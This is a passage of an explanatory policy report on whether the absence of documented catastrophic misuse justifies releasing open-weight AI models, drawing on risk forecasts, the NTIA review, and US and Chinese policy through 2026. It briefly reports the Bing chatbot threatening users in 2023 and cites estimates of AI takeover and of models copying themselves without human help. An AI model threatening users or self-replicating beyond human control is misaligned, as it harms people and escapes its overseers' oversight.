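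He estimated the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubted that the everyday benefits of open release were worth that much. He still concluded that releasing these models was probably better overall. Outside researchers can examine and retrain open-weight models, which may help them learn how to control more powerful AI, and open release may make the public more aware of what AI can do.

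The conclusion depends on how likely a much larger disaster is. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If open release causes 100,000 deaths a year, each year of it must reduce that larger toll by one part in 16,000 to prevent as many deaths as it causes. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has little reason to accept the deaths from open release.

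Even so, he would not campaign for open release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. In the meantime, he wanted developers to remove virology data from training, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. He thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk.

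One commenter argued that developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing only small models, because safety researchers had mostly worked with smaller models and barely used the largest DeepSeek ones. Another pointed out that people have thought of many cheap ways for terrorists to do great damage, but terrorists rarely try them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that even a handful of slightly competent attempts would justify probabilities this low.

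The absence of documented catastrophic misuse is very weak evidence for or against his estimate, because an average of 100,000 deaths a year could consist of 30 million deaths in one year out of 300 and none in the rest.

### What the numbers implied for the record so far

The table applies each annual estimate to all 3.4 years since Llama 2. This makes an attack look more likely than most of the forecasters would have thought, because several estimates are for 2028 or assume better models than those available in 2023.

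| Forecast | Event | Chance per year | Chance of none in 3.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 99% |
| Williams and colleagues, if AI matches top virologists | The same | 1.5% | 95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, after the laboratory trial | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 99% |
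| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, with AI help | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 1.0% | 97% |
| Greenblatt, added by open release | Pandemic like COVID-19 | 0.1–0.33% | About 99% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 3% | 90% |

Under all these forecasts, a record with no documented catastrophes was by far the most likely outcome. That record doesn't show whether the experts were alarmist or right, because it is still too short to distinguish such low rates from each other or from zero.

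Most of the forecasts also concern disasters thousands of times larger than the yardstick's 50 casualties. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 0.3 percent chance to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and a much higher chance to a chemical attack that injures 60. Only the 2026 survey covered deaths on roughly the yardstick's scale, and it combined attacks with accidents.

### How reliable the experts are

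The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first round of the laboratory survey, a quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A slightly different panel could easily have produced a different median.

No forecaster has a track record on events this rare. The superforecasters qualified through geopolitical tournaments, whose questions resolved soon enough to score. An event with an annual chance of 0.3 percent happens about once in 330 years, so no one can check whether a forecaster who gives that number is accurate.

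The panels may also contain too many worried people. Williams and colleagues recruited some of their experts from biosecurity think tanks and from workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people who consider the danger serious are probably more common. Terrorism specialists have tended to expect less danger. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, for example, argues that worst-case speculation has shaped many of the feared threats. These specialists may have the opposite bias, because they study what terrorists did with older technology.

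Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI in predictions that could be checked. They expected it to take about five years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, which is a reason to think their risk estimates are too low. They then expected it to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did, which is a reason to think the estimates are too high, and the two errors do not necessarily cancel out.

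The laboratory survey is weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. Superforecasters predicted the result most accurately and virologists least accurately, but this ranking held in only a little over 75 percent of the random resamples the Forecasting Research Institute drew from the data. The 15 most accurate forecasters, ten of them superforecasters, also gave a lower median estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 0.10 percent after seeing the results. Predicting how many novices will finish a laboratory task is a different skill from predicting how many people will attempt mass murder, so their lower estimate deserves only a little extra weight.

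## How governments and companies have used the lack of incidents

Governments and companies have argued that there is too little evidence of danger to restrict open-weight models yet. The absence of attacks gives this argument some support, but many who make it rely mainly on other reasons. Governments and companies have seldom made the stronger claim that the models are safe because nobody has caused a catastrophe with them.

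### The US review of 2024

The fullest official version of the argument is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had called for a report on the risks and benefits of published weights, with policy recommendations. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024.

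The order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA left out those with fewer than 10 billion. That limit was already out of date. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which fell below it, beat Llama 2 70B on several tests.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
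- It comes from future open models, over and above those that people can already download.

The last condition makes sense for a regulator, but its baseline moves, so many small increases in risk could pass the test one at a time. NTIA warned that, even under this test, releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, offered more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs the expertise and equipment to make the agent. NTIA was less confident about future models, especially those much better at multi-step reasoning. Six months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained for such reasoning.

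NTIA considered the marginal risk from hacking unclear, because attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and AI might merely continue the trend. NTIA expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deception. OpenAI had told NTIA about state-linked hackers who used ChatGPT, which suggested that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

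NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks, leave developers free to publish weights for now, and keep the option of restricting some future models.

NTIA based this conclusion mostly on research into what the models could add to existing tools, and less on the absence of attacks. People were already using open image generators to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. This was the one area where NTIA had many incidents, but it did not recommend restricting weights there either. Those generators had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, the minimum for the models under review, so restrictions on those models would not have covered them.

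### Evidence that may come too late

NTIA admitted that evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after" developers had built or released models with the dangerous capabilities. It also wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, because the capability may be impossible to remove afterwards. A government that follows NTIA's advice could therefore wait for evidence that arrives too late to use.

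NTIA's solution was to watch closed models. If a closed model can do something dangerous, an open one will probably be able to do it later. NTIA called the time in between the "policymaking runway". Its *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* collects estimates of this lag from the public comments. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. In hacking, the lag had fallen to between four and seven months by July 2026, according to the UK's AI Security Institute.

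Half a year is enough time for automated tests but not for a study like the eight-week laboratory trial, which took more than a year in total.

The review's appendix sketches how officials could decide when to act. For each kind of weapon, they would ask how much training a person needs to make it with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The table shows the responses NTIA suggested considering. In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting specific ingredients, and "retraining" means stricter controls on how customers retrain closed models.

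| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Materials or retraining |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Materials |
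| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or retraining | Models, materials or retraining | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

NTIA presented this as an illustration, not as a set of real thresholds. The responses in it depend on who could make a weapon, not on whether an attack has happened. Officials would learn who could make one by having experts test the models. By this standard, the lack of attacks doesn't justify leaving models unrestricted, and even an attack might not justify restrictions if the attacker had a doctorate.

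Nobody has published the evidence needed to say which column applies today, since the laboratory trials tested only novices.

### A six-step test for claims of danger

NTIA took its wording on marginal risk to society from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 co-authors worked at universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face. They proposed six steps for assessing whether open models make a particular kind of misuse worse:

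1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2. They stressed that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but that it cannot show an added risk by itself.

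Past incidents matter most at the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, of which there were many real cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because they were "unaware of existing evidence" that malicious users had succeeded with open models. The low rating also assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improved models would not greatly favour attackers.

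In August 2026, the security firm TeamT5 reported that a Chinese hacking group was using DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, which is close to the kind of evidence that had been missing. DeepSeek had published R1 nineteen months earlier and could no longer withdraw it. The low estimate of risk may well have been right in 2024, but the evidence against it came after the release, as NTIA had feared.

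Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The framework can therefore show that a warning is unproven, but not that releasing the model is wise.

### How much of the monitoring exists

The value of advice to wait for evidence depends on how well that evidence is collected. In 2024 NTIA wrote that the US government did not have the capacity to monitor many of the risks of open-weight models or respond to them effectively. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Despite this, some but not all of the monitoring NTIA recommended exists.

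| Recommended monitoring | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government tests of leading models | CAISI does this in the United States, and the AI Security Institute in the UK |
| Measuring how far open models trail closed ones | Good estimates for hacking, poor ones for biology |
| Compulsory audits or disclosures | Some state rules, such as California's SB 53 |
| Risk indicators with thresholds for action | Apparently no public federal set |
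| Tracking of misuse after release | Mostly companies' reports on their own closed models, plus work by security firms and researchers |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks. In February 2025, the United States had one of them, a government institute for testing models. Officials had proposed two more, a register of advanced models and reports on computing power. The United States had no general requirement to report AI incidents or to monitor models after release, while the European Union had adopted both requirements.

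SB 53 has since filled part of the gap by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state of California. But developers cannot report private misuse they never see. The EU's voluntary code for developers accounts for this difficulty. According to Özcan and colleagues, it calls for open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on their models.

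### Who has to prove what

In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress appealed to the lack of incidents when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They wrote, in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but in the same veto message he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

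Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers made a more careful version of the case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because laws based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. But they expected much riskier models soon and called for an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also wanted researchers and officials to agree in advance which discoveries would call for which responses.

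Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, arguing that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". But nobody fully understands what risks a new model adds until people have used it for some time. By then its weights may be public, so lawmakers who followed this standard strictly could almost never act in time.

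Casper and colleagues think that the available evidence is biased towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

Their example of the last problem is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up on its tenth launch in 1986 after nine successes. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since they rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent with 95 percent confidence. But engineers also knew that hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier missions, and some had warned about the seals. The disaster is therefore a good argument for studying near misses and testing components.

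Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They point out that the original article did not disclose that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies. Such ties are a good reason to examine an argument closely, but they don't refute it, and some uncertainty about AI is real.

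Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two types of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers can do, such as publishing a certain model. "Process" rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks, keep records or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

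Critics reply that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers to pass them.

The two camps agree more than their language suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more disclosure and monitoring. In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, treated predictions and modelling as evidence alongside observed harms. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and reporting, and which both camps could largely accept. The change did not depend on an AI-enabled catastrophe, since none had happened in the year since the veto.

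The distinction between process rules and substantive rules is harder to apply to open weights. A duty to test a model before publishing it looks like a process rule, but if the tests find a serious danger, the developer has to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability. A law that required the developer to do one or the other would be substantive.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". They may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

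Wrongly restricting an open-weight model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a government can lift a restriction but nobody can recall a released model. This favours some caution with the most capable models, but not restricting every model, since people lose a model's benefits for as long as they cannot use it.

Özcan and colleagues would go further and make openness depend on "demonstrated safety". They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because people may learn that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it. They also say that the lack of catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, but for recent models the evidence is so weak that the overstatement hardly affects their practical advice.

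One proposal would let most models remain open. Developers would share the most capable ones in stages, starting with vetted researchers, an approach already used for some medical databases. Other researchers could experiment in a controlled environment without getting the weights.

The main difficulty with requiring developers to prove a model safe is that tests can't prove it, so developers might never be able to publish a very capable one. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any form of open release. Defenders of open models could reasonably answer that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. A workable rule would have to specify which tests are enough.

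### What restrictions would cost

Open weights have benefits that a closed service cannot easily match. Hospitals and banks can use a model without sending private data to another company. Academics can examine and alter a model's internal workings, which helps them study safety. Small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices.

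Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that open and closed models play complementary roles. But the economic value of open models is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but they found few studies of open-weight AI.

Restrictions in one country would leave models from other countries available. NTIA made this point in 2024, when many of the leading open models were American. The objection is stronger now that the best open models are Chinese.

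In hindsight, those who opposed restrictions in 2023 look mostly right. If governments had banned open-weight language models after the Llama 2 hackathon, they would have given up years of research and products without preventing any known catastrophe. The hackathon's organisers could fairly reply that their warning was about future models.

The lack of incidents cannot settle whether restricting open-weight models is worthwhile, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion a year in lost benefits. It would be worth the cost if it prevented ten cyberattacks a year that each did $1 billion of damage, or if it removed a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. Ten such cyberattacks a year already look unlikely. GLM-5.3 has been available for only about three months, but at that rate there would be just an 8 percent chance of having seen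 none in that time. Three months without a pandemic, however, are almost no evidence about a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

The lack of incidents should somewhat reassure people who worry mainly about frequent, moderately large attacks, but it gives those who worry mainly about a rare pandemic little reason to change their minds.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models and told agencies to support open models, to help start-ups and researchers and to promote American influence abroad. The plan did not base this policy on the lack of attacks. It addressed misuse separately, asking CAISI to test advanced models for national security risks and calling for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

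In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. It remained unclear how the framework would treat open-weight models.

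Early access would be especially valuable for open-weight models, and the tests of Kimi K3 before its release show that it is feasible. Under such a system, officials give little weight to the lack of past incidents because they look at what the next model can do.

The US government has much more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1.

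### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Kimi K3 made open weights a political issue again in July 2026 because it nearly matched the best American models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* describes reports that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

On July 24, a group of technology companies and industry organisations responded with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 32 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia and Meta (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026), and 235 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Willison thought the fear of restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

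The signatories based their case mainly on the benefits of openness, not on the lack of incidents. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a published model and cannot easily trace altered copies. But they argued that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as capable. They added that closed models are not inherently safe, and that relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. Their call to avoid premature restrictions does assume that there isn't yet enough evidence to justify them.

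The argument that open-weight models help defenders is strongest for cybersecurity. A company can use a downloaded model to find and fix flaws in its own software without showing the code to anyone else. However, defenders could get some of the same help from closed models, and attackers gain if software companies are slow to fix flaws.

The argument is weaker for biology, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a post three days after the letter. He worried that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a new vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. He wanted developers to investigate this through "rigorous pre-release testing" rather than assume the answer.

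Anthropic had not signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the company as the most prominent holdout and reports that critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that he called less capable open models "a public good". But eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that he also argued that open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor their use.

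Anthropic wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This position gives the lack of incidents almost no weight, since a new model would have to pass the tests even if no earlier model had been catastrophically misused. The company has a commercial interest in whether such tests are required, but they would apply to its own models too.

The proposal leaves two hard questions open. Anthropic does not want to ban all open-weight models, but compulsory tests would have little effect unless developers had to withhold some models that failed. American rules would also not bind a developer in China. Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals, who could download the models anyway.

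### China and the control of chips

China has paid little attention to catastrophic misuse in its rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that the measures deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The researchers also report doubts about whether the Chinese government will always let companies publish their best models, since it may come to see those models as strategic assets. A restriction imposed for that reason would have nothing to do with the lack of attacks.

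American officials have tried to influence Chinese models by controlling the supply of chips. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill. The case for such controls rests mainly on military and commercial rivalry with China and depends little on whether terrorist attacks have occurred.

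The controls could still affect the risk from open weights. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these data centres. That would give governments and software companies longer to prepare for each new model, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.
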